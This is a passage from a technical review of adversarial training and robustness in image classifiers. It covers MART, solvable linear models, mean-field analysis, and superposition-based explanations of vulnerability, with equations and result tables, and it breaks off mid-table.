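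The MART method applies the penalty to every image, weighted by one minus the probability of the true class. The penalty therefore counts most for images that the network gets wrong, and the network can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer with and without the attack. MART also trains on the true labels of the attacked images, with an extra term that lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class.

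For ResNet-18, MART raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 47.55% to 55.57%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.44% to 83.07%. MART also reduced robust overfitting. A wide ResNet's robust accuracy fell 1.2 points from its peak by the end of training with MART, compared with 3.4 points with plain adversarial training. Removing MART's penalty made this drop larger. PGD may overestimate these gains, as it did for several other penalties.

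*A3T* (2022) attributes training errors to nearby examples of another class, which prevent the network from fitting the misclassified image. Attacking such an image adds more conflicting examples to the same region, so A3T treats these images separately and perturbs them to lower the loss. This reduces their influence on the decision boundary.

### Do the errors protect, or the lack of memorisation?

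An example from Sanyal and colleagues separates the two possibilities. The inputs lie in short intervals on a line, a hidden rule assigns each interval to one of two classes, and some training labels are flipped. A classifier restricted to rules of the right kind recovers the hidden rule, which is perfectly accurate and robust but does not fit any of the flipped labels. A more flexible classifier can fit all the labels and still be accurate on new inputs, but at least 10% of inputs are then vulnerable. If the flipped labels are corrected, the first classifier has no training errors but is otherwise unchanged and just as robust, so the errors were not what made it robust.

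In real networks, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that reducing memorisation improves robustness without adversarial training. The paper measures memorisation by how well a network can also learn a random label for each training image, and it penalises this ability. On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under all the attacks tested. The attack budget was only 1/255, and the network without the penalty had 16.6% accuracy under PGD at that budget. The penalty may also have other effects, so this is supporting evidence rather than proof.

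A more direct test would be to remove the images that a robust network misclassifies and train again. Robustness should fall if the errors themselves protect it, because few would remain, but it should survive if the protection comes from avoiding memorisation, because there would be little left to memorise. Dong and colleagues came close to this test when they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the confidence of several networks and trained adversarially on only the highest-ranked ones. A network should make the fewest errors on these images, and the late fall in robust accuracy disappeared when training used only them.

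## Models in which the whole of training can be solved

The 2021 model takes its largest logits from an already trained network. Other models derive the classifier, and its clean and robust accuracy, from the data and the training rule. Most describe linear classifiers on random data, which differ greatly from deep networks on photographs. In the linear models, adversarial training mainly makes the classifier rely less on features that an attacker can easily change. This lowers clean accuracy, and it can also lower robust accuracy when examples are scarce.

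### Linear classifiers with many inputs and examples

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) solves adversarial training for a linear classifier with two classes. Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_x$. The label $y$ is the sign of $\theta_0 \cdot x/\sqrt d$, apart from random noise of strength $\tau$, where $\theta_0$ is a hidden vector called the "teacher". The classifier learns weights $\theta$ from $n$ examples and predicts the sign of its score, $\theta \cdot x/\sqrt d$. The size of this score corresponds to the logit gap.

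In a linear classifier, an $\ell_2$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ shifts the score against the true class by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2/\sqrt d$, which is the same for every input. The inner maximisation in adversarial training therefore disappears, and training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n g\!\left(\frac{y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}{\sqrt d} - \varepsilon_t\frac{\|\theta\|_2}{\sqrt d}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$$

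Here $g(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ is the cross-entropy for two classes, $\varepsilon_t$ is the budget during training and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Tanner and colleagues also allow attacks that are stronger in some directions than in others.

The trained weights $\hat\theta$ depend on the random training set. But as $n$ and $d$ grow with a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/d$, three averages over the weights settle to values that no longer vary from one training set to the next:

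$$m = \frac{\theta_0^T\Sigma_x\hat\theta}{d}, \qquad q = \frac{\hat\theta^T\Sigma_x\hat\theta}{d}, \qquad A = \frac{\|\hat\theta\|_2^2}{d}$$

The first measures how well the classifier's score agrees with the teacher's, the second is the variance of the classifier's score, and $\sqrt A$ is how far an attacker can shift that score per unit of budget. If $\rho$ is the variance of the teacher's score, the clean error (one minus clean accuracy) is

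$$E_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{m}{\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)\,q}}$$

An attack also flips some inputs that the classifier gets right. Their share is the boundary error:

$$E_{\text{bnd}} = \int_0^{\varepsilon\sqrt{A/q}} \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{-m\nu/\sqrt q}{\sqrt{2(\rho+\tau^2-m^2/q)}}\right)\frac{e^{-\nu^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,d\nu$$

The variable $\nu$ is the size of the score in units of its standard deviation, so the integral covers the inputs within the attacker's reach. The complementary error function, erfc, restricts it to those that the classifier gets right. The robust error is the clean error plus the boundary error. Doubling all the weights doubles $m$ and quadruples $q$ and $A$, which leaves these errors unchanged. This theory therefore treats the logit scale correctly, unlike equation 9 of the 2021 model.

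To find the averages, one solves eight coupled equations, four that depend on the loss and the training budget and four that depend on the covariances. One of the second group is

$$m = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat m\,\bar\theta^2}{\lambda + \hat V\omega + \hat P\zeta}\right]$$

The average is taken over directions in input space. In each direction, $\omega$ is the variance of the data, $\bar\theta$ is the rescaled component of the teacher and $\zeta$ is the strength of the training attack. The quantities with hats are further unknowns. The term $\hat P\zeta$ is zero without adversarial training and otherwise adds to the weight decay $\lambda$, so adversarial training acts partly like an extra weight penalty in the directions it defends.

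The equations have no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve them by starting from a guess and updating the values until they stop changing. This requires no training set. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates, averaged over 20 runs, agreed well with the results.

### The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

A small example shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose the labels have no noise, half the coordinates are strong (variance 5), half are weak (variance 0.2), and the teacher's squared weights average 1 in both halves. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift a weak coordinate as easily as a strong one, although the weak one is less predictive of the label. Consider classifiers with the teacher's weights, except that those on the weak coordinates are multiplied by a factor $u$. For $u = 0.5$, the formulas give $m = 2.55$, $q = 2.525$, $A = 0.625$ and $\rho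 = 2.6$.

| Factor $u$ on weak coordinates | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 9.87% | 9.87% |
| 0.5 | 3.11% | 5.44% | 8.55% |
| 0 | 6.28% | 4.19% | 10.47% |

The exact copy of the teacher makes no clean errors, but halving its weak weights makes it more robust. Ignoring the weak coordinates works less well than halving their weights. These scaling factors are chosen by hand, whereas the eight equations give the weighting that training reaches for a given $\varepsilon_t$.

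When all coordinates are of one kind, a classifier cannot lower its robust error by giving up clean accuracy. If they all have variance 1, for example, 15.9% of inputs lie within 0.2 of the decision boundary, whatever its direction. A classifier that matches the teacher perfectly therefore has a robust error of 15.9%, all of it boundary error. A classifier whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the teacher's has a smaller boundary error, 9.2%, but only because it already misclassifies many of the inputs near the boundary. Its clean error is 14.4%, which brings its robust error to 23.6%. Tanner and colleagues proved that in this case, as data become plentiful, the effect of adversarial training on either error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\alpha$.

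For two kinds of coordinates and unlimited data, they proved that shifting the defence towards the less robust kind raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The robust error falls if the attacker's budget is small enough. Strong enough adversarial training can completely neutralise an attack acting mostly in directions that don't affect the teacher's output. If the attack acts along the teacher's own direction, some trade-off remains and there is a single best training budget.

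### Checks on real images

Tanner and colleagues tested these ideas on linear classifiers of real images. They converted the images to principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and trained the classifiers without attacks. They then split the components into robust and non-robust ones and attacked each group separately.

| Data | Clean error | All components attacked | Only robust ones | Only non-robust ones |
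|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars against trucks | 22.25% | 26.45% | 22.30% | 26.45% |
| FashionMNIST, odd against even classes | 3.96% | 6.35% | 4.27% | 5.95% |

Nearly all the damage came through the non-robust components. This result is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers chose the cutoff between robust and non-robust components by hand so that the non-robust ones would explain most of the boundary error.

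A second experiment compared defences on CIFAR-10. Standard training gave a clean error of 22.25%. Adversarial training gave 19.50% when it protected all components equally, 19.65% when it protected low-variance components more, and 22.10% when it protected high-variance components more. The first two defences clearly improved clean accuracy, whereas the theory for plentiful data predicts that defending non-robust features lowers it. The likely reason is a shortage of data. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of cars and trucks, only four for each of the 2,500 components, and the standard classifier's training error was just 7.49%. An extra weight penalty would reduce such overfitting.

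*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to other attacks and weight penalties. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts the score in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values. When examples are few and the attack budget is large, a penalty on that sum works better than the usual penalty on squared weights. With as many examples as coordinates, the best exponent for the penalty falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows. The predictions closely matched simulations in 1,000 dimensions, run with ten random seeds. The simulations use the same Gaussian inputs as the theory, so they test the mathematics but not whether it applies to images.

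### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few examples, the extra penalty can fall on the wrong feature. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for inputs in which one coordinate determines the label. That coordinate is $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining $d-1$ coordinates are random noise. In what they call a directed attack, the attacker may change only the informative coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so the true class never changes.

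If there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, a classifier can separate the training set using noise alone. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin it can achieve this way, which for noise of variance 1 is roughly $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$. The maximum-margin classifier then combines the two sources of information, weighting the informative coordinate and the noise in the ratio $r/2$ to $\gamma$. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon_t$ moves the examples towards the boundary along the informative coordinate, and the ratio becomes $r/2 - \varepsilon_t$ to $\gamma$. The classifier therefore relies more on noise. Its error under an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ is

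$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_t)(r/2-\varepsilon)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The error always rises with $\varepsilon_t$.

With $r = 12$, 1,000 coordinates and 50 examples, $\gamma$ is about 4.5. Under an attack with budget 4.5, standard training gives an error of about 2%. Adversarial training with the same budget gives about 31%, because it cuts the weight on the informative coordinate, relative to the noise, to a quarter of its value under standard training. Simulations closely matched the predicted increase.

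An $\ell_2$ attack would not change the direction of the maximum-margin solution, because it lowers the margin of every classifier with unit-norm weights by the same amount.

Clarysse and colleagues also found the reversal in trained image classifiers. They attacked CIFAR-10 images by covering a 2-by-2 patch with a black square. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets of the training data, but lowered it, as usual, on large subsets. They report the same pattern for other visible corruptions that remove information about the object, such as motion blur and poor lighting. The direction of the effect and its dependence on sample size therefore match the prediction, but for a different kind of attack from the barely visible perturbations used in standard benchmarks.

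### Following the weights during training

The theories so far describe the classifier at the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives the whole course of training under stochastic gradient descent, where each step updates the weights using one new example from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. As the number of coordinates $d$ grows, the random course of training approaches the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations, with deviations that shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. The equations track the loss under attack, the length of the weight vector and its distance from the best robust solution.

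The clearest results are for a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class, with inputs from a single Gaussian. If its prediction is off by $e$, the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation increases the size of the error to $|e| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. Let $R$ be half the mean squared error without an attack. Averaging half the squared error over Gaussian inputs then gives

$$R_{\text{adv}} = R + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{2R}\,\|\theta\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

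Sabelli shows that training on this loss behaves like ridge regression with a penalty and a learning rate that change along the way. Both depend on the ratio $s = \|\theta\|_2/\sqrt{2R}$. The learning rate is multiplied by $1 + \varepsilon s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\,s}{1 + \varepsilon s\sqrt{2/\pi}}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the learning rate is 1.4 times its nominal value and the penalty is 0.46. When the fit improves to $s = 10$, the learning rate rises to five times its nominal value and the penalty drops to 0.06. Adversarial training thus penalises the weights less as the fit improves.

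If $s$ converges, each weight ends at a fraction $\omega/(\omega+\lambda_{\text{eff}})$ of its true value, where $\omega$ is the variance of the data in that direction. With a final penalty $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ of 0.46, a weight ends at 92% of its true value if the variance is 5, and at 30% if the variance is 0.2. The same discounting of low-variance coordinates lowered the robust error in the two-variance example.

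Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust solution. In ordinary least squares without label noise, any sufficiently small constant rate guarantees it, because a perfect fit makes every error zero and the updates stop. Under attack, an error of $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ remains even at a perfect fit, so each new example keeps changing the weights. The learning rate therefore has to shrink near the solution.

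Sabelli compares the theory with training runs on simulated Gaussian data, and the curves match closely. Because training never reuses an example, the theory cannot show robust overfitting.

### Random deep networks

Deep networks require a different simplification. Mean-field theory treats a very wide network with random weights statistically, which is justified near the start of training, when the weights are still close to their random initial values. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) applies this theory to adversarial training without any assumption about the data.

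Kumano and colleagues first showed that in a wide random network, the entries of the Jacobian behave like independent Gaussian variables with variance $\omega^L/d$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In ReLU networks, neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. For these networks, $\omega$ is half the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$, which they define so that it does not depend on the network's width. Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in ResNet-18, increase $\omega$ by one.

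The Jacobian limits how far an attack can move the outputs. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the largest change in any output is at most about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\;\omega^{L/2}$$

With MNIST's 784 pixels, a budget of 0.3 and $\omega = 1$, this is 6.7. Kumano and colleagues add this bound to the ordinary loss and reduce the sum by gradient descent. The bound lowers the weight variance at a rate proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the width $N$.

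In a network without shortcuts, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by $\omega$ during backpropagation, so $\omega$ must stay close to one for the early layers to learn. The shrinking weights reduce $\omega$. If it falls to 0.63, the squared gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size over three layers but to a ten-thousandth over twenty. Deep, narrow networks without shortcuts should therefore become untrainable under adversarial training, even from a good starting point. Shortcuts keep $\omega$ above one, so networks with them should train normally.

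The experiments on MNIST support this. At a budget of 0.3, a 20-layer network without shortcuts could not fit the training set with 256 neurons per layer, but could with 512. Standard training fitted the data at every depth and width tested. In 10-layer networks, the measured weight variance also declined as predicted over the first 2,000 steps.

The theory gives a family of curves for the border between trainable and untrainable networks, one for each length of time over which the random-network description is assumed to hold. The qualitative prediction passed its test, but Kumano and colleagues fitted the border's position to the results by choosing the curve for 160 steps.

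The theory also does little to explain why adversarial training produces robust networks. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all weights by the same factor changes only the logit scale. The predicted early decline in weight variance could therefore reduce the loss term without making any image harder to attack. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results diverge from real networks as training goes on, but they report that width strongly affected robustness after full training. This fits their analysis of network capacity, which suggests that width should grow with the square of the depth.

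### Where training without attacks leads

Standard training on separable data leads a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary as the logits grow without limit. In a network with hidden layers, training favours a large margin measured by the logit gap relative to the size of the weights. This margin can differ from the distance between the inputs and the boundary.

An example with $k$ groups of inputs shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the groups' centres all have length $R$ and are at right angles to one another, and half the groups belong to each class. The weight vector of the maximum-margin linear classifier is then proportional to the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. An attacker can shift an input slightly away from all the centres of its own class and towards all those of the other. A perturbation of length $R/\sqrt k$ is enough to flip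 a prediction, which is $0.14R$ with 50 groups.

A ReLU network can do much better if it has one neuron per group that switches on only when the input reaches more than halfway along that group's centre. Perturbing a centre by less than $R/2$ then leaves its group's neuron on and all the others off. A robust solution therefore exists, but training may not find it.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites proofs by Frei and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) can lead to solutions that are less robust than they could be. It also cites a contrasting result by Min and Vidal that shallow networks with a polynomial version of the ReLU reach robust solutions when the data form clusters. Whether standard training favours robustness thus depends on details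 such as the activation function.

Even when training does head for the most robust solution, it may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0. After both neurons have specialised, each on one example, the boundary is at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

where $w_1, w_2$ are the neurons' weights and $b_1, b_2$ their biases. The numerator approaches a constant $c$ that depends on the starting values. The denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, as the gaps do in linear classifiers. The boundary's distance from 0 is therefore about $c/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

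With $c = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, the boundary is about 0.11 from its best position after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100 million. The nearest example is then 0.89 and 0.95 away, respectively, compared with the best possible distance of 1. A classifier can therefore be close to optimal even when it converges slowly, although a less balanced start would leave the boundary further off. In their experiments, Smorodinsky and colleagues simulated this minimal setting with several common ways of choosing the starting weights, and convergence was often even slower than the theorem suggests.

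## Models of overlapping features, tested on image classifiers

Some solvable models describe networks that must store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so an attacker can combine many small disturbances into a large one. In toy models, this overlap makes networks vulnerable, and a formula predicts the attack. In image classifiers, attacks show part of the predicted pattern, but classifiers with little overlap in their last layer are about as easy to fool as those with a lot.

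### How overlap helps an attacker

A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 outputs can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated error.

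Two features can share a single dimension if they are rarely active together. Suppose a layer stores $h = x_1 - x_2$, and two outputs recover the features as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. When only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. When $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong. If each feature is independently active in 5% of inputs, both are active in one input in 400.

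Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a larger version of this model. Each of $n$ features is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into $m$ hidden units and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. The column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Before the ReLU, the output for that feature is

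$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i$$

The interference is the sum over the other features. On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so the interference is usually small and a negative bias $b_i$ can suppress it. But an attacker can change all the inputs at once, choosing each change so that they all push the output in the same direction.

Suppose 100 features have directions of length one, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. For each feature, the squared overlaps with all 100 directions (including its own) then add up to 100/20 = 5. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore shift one output by $0.1\sqrt{5}$, or 0.22, before the ReLU, compared with 0.1 if the features didn't overlap. Four fifths of the shift comes from the 99 other features, although each changes by only about 0.009.

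Elhage and colleagues measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, estimated as $\|W\|_F^2/m$. The sum of the squared weights, $\|W\|_F^2$, approximates the number of stored features because each one's direction has a length of about one. They attacked the models with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that do not involve superposition. For example, the pixel-summing classifier of Fawzi and colleagues is fragile even though it computes only one score.

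### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They first trained 30 models on data whose features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Models trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, with two features sharing one dimension.

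Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make models with sparse features look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active. If so, the experiment understates the effect of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition, by training models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they compared in detail, average interference was twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the amount of superposition is not the only factor. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable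 than others.

These models reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so "vulnerable" means that an attack raises the reconstruction error. The printed formula for features per dimension divides by the 100 features instead of the 20 hidden units. This is presumably a mistake, since the ratio could hardly exceed one if it were calculated that way.

Adversarial training might reduce superposition only as a side effect of discarding features that are easy to attack. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose values were one-thirtieth as large. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the standard model kept all 100. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks are fragile because they rely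 on brittle features. On this view, superposition falls simply because fewer features remain.

However, the set-up makes this outcome likely. Elimadi's attacks are a tenth as long as the average input, and the strong features account for most of that input's length. At the highest sparsity tested, an attack's length is about 0.9, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. An attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so a model gains little by storing it.

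### Looking for superposition in ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so their overlaps cannot be computed directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct a layer's outputs from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few at a time. They trained the autoencoders on publicly available ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed per input, the layer outputs of the more robust networks were consistently easier to reconstruct.

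Gorton and Lewis take the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder has more to reconstruct when a layer of a given size stores more features. They could not think of another change that would lower the error, but a simpler representation would also lower it. For example, 64 features at right angles are not in superposition, but if all are active at once, an autoencoder limited to 32 directions cannot reconstruct them all. If the network discards half of these features, its activations become easier to reconstruct without any change in overlap. The paper also lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are the widths in ResNet-50, while those in ResNet-18 are 64 to 512.

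In another test, PGD raised the number of active dictionary directions in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. An increase would be expected if attacks work through many overlapping features, but the autoencoders may also use more directions for any unfamiliar input, regardless of why the attack succeeds.

These results concern only the effect of robustness on superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, reducing it in a real network should make that network more robust. Gorton and Lewis could not test this because they had no way to control superposition in ResNet-18.

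Even the effect of adversarial training on superposition is disputed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but counted "effective features". If $p_i$ is dictionary direction $i$'s share of the total activation, the count is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Ten directions with equal shares count as ten features, and a rarely active direction adds little to the count. In toy models, this count correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

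On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the feature count by up to 100% for two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% for ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while deeper ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition. However, their count measures how many features a layer uses, not how much the features' directions overlap. A robust network could store more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps.

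### Deriving the best attack on a bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy model that classifies. Each of $K$ classes has one or more inputs that count as evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network squeezes the inputs into $m$ dimensions and computes the logits from there:

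$$h = W_e x, \qquad z_c = w_c \cdot h$$

If $m$ is smaller than $K$, the class vectors $w_c$ cannot all be at right angles to one another. A simple rule determines the correct class, so one can recompute it after an attack. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction but not the correct class.

Suppose the attacker wants to move an input from class $s$ to class $t$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of $t$ over $s$ by

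$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e \delta = \delta \cdot W_e^T (w_t - w_s)$$

For a given length, this product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation with an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\, \frac{W_e^T (w_t - w_s)}{\|W_e^T (w_t - w_s)\|_2}$$

This is the first-order rule for flipping a prediction, and it is exact here because the network is linear. In the trained models, an input's direction in the bottleneck nearly matched the vector $w_c$ of the class it supports, so the attack changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$.

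In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, three classes share two dimensions, and each class has one input. The first two class vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack goes from class 1 to class 2. If the third vector is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the best perturbation is proportional to (−1, 1, 0) and does not change the third input. If it is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the best perturbation is proportional to (−1, 1, −1.41), so the third input changes most, although it is not evidence for class 1 or class 2. The second arrangement is also more fragile, since a perturbation about 30% shorter closes the same logit gap. Both arrangements have two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine the attack.

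Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with the perturbations PGD found, using five trained models per setting. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave about 0.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. PGD follows the loss gradient, and in a linear network that gradient points along $\delta^*$ whenever one wrong class has almost all the wrong-class probability, even if no class vectors overlap. Attacks that do not use the network's gradient, such as SPSA and Square, are a harder test. With 90 classes and a smaller budget, the similarity was 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square.

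### Removing the overlap in the toy model

When $m$ equals $K$, the model learns class vectors at right angles. The best perturbation then changes only the evidence for the two classes involved, so it cannot flip the prediction without changing the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues attempted 1,000 attacks on such models at each budget, and none succeeded.

They also raised the number of classes while keeping the width fixed. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

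| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole decline, since five classes in five dimensions gave 92.0% and four classes in two dimensions gave 75.8%. The ratio of classes to dimensions alone does not determine robustness, because the two rows differ.

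### When attacks fool a second model

Feature geometry could also explain attack transfer, where a perturbation made for one network fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten toy models on each of three kinds of data and compared all 45 pairs for each kind. They measured geometric similarity as the correlation between two models' feature overlaps. The similarities given here are for six classes in two dimensions.

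| Training data | Geometric similarity | Attack transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Classes' evidence is independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes are active in fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours are often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Correlations in the data constrain how a model can arrange its features, so separately trained models arrange them similarly. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two models have the same best perturbations if a rotation of the bottleneck turns one into the other.

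But two such models also compute identical logits for every input, because the rotation cancels between the encoder and the class vectors. Any two networks that compute the same function share their adversarial examples, with or without superposition. The more informative result is that attacks went from almost never transferring to almost always transferring when only the correlations in the training data changed.

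### Predicting attacks on image classifiers

To test the theory on images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the logits of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The layer's width ranged from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number.

For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, the theory predicts a profile made up of the value $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$. The measured profile is the first-order change that the actual perturbation causes in each class's logit. In one example, an attack that changed an image's classification from truck to car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit, as predicted.

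Much of this design is worth copying. The predicted profile comes from the last layer's weights alone, so it has no adjustable constant and is fixed before any attack. The researchers varied the width of the narrow layer while keeping the data and training recipe the same, and repeated this with five random seeds. They also left the source and target classes out when comparing the two profiles, because a successful attack guarantees agreement there.

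The comparison still needs a baseline, because some correlation is built in. The logits are a linear function of the narrow layer, so both profiles consist of the same class vectors multiplied by some direction in that layer. With only two dimensions, there are few directions to choose from. Suppose the class vectors are evenly spread and the attack pushes in a random direction, as long as it favours the target over the source. The expected correlation is then well above zero in narrow layers. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 2/255:

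| Width | Average overlap of class vectors | Measured correlation | Expected with a random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | about 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | about 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | about 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | about 0 |

The measured values are higher at every width, so the predicted pattern is real. But Stevinson and colleagues also treat the decline from 0.89 to 0.16 as a confirmed prediction, even though most of it would occur with random pushes too.

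CIFAR-100 gives better evidence, because the measured correlation fell from 0.61 at a width of 20 to 0.34 at a width of 100, while the same calculation gives less than 0.2 at all these widths. The pattern also appeared in other architectures. In ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, correlations ranged from 0.80 down to 0.33 while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so lower accuracy in networks with narrow layers does not explain the result.

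Networks trained with different seeds had similar overlaps, with related classes such as cat and dog close together. This agreement disappeared when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. That network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class vectors were evenly spaced in an order that varied from seed to seed. The shared geometry therefore seems to reflect which classes are hard for a network to distinguish. If this geometry explains why attacks transfer, perturbations should transfer less well between such pretrained networks, but the image experiments did not measure transfer.

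Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without a narrow layer, where weight decay had a similar effect because it concentrated the features in fewer dimensions. As they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the features' variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities, though their evidence is the pattern of the attacks rather than a fall in robust accuracy.

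### Whether less overlap makes an image classifier robust

Removing the overlap stopped the attacks in the toy model but made little difference in the vision transformers. Stevinson and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks at 2/255 and on images degraded by blur, noise or weather effects.

| Width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on degraded images |
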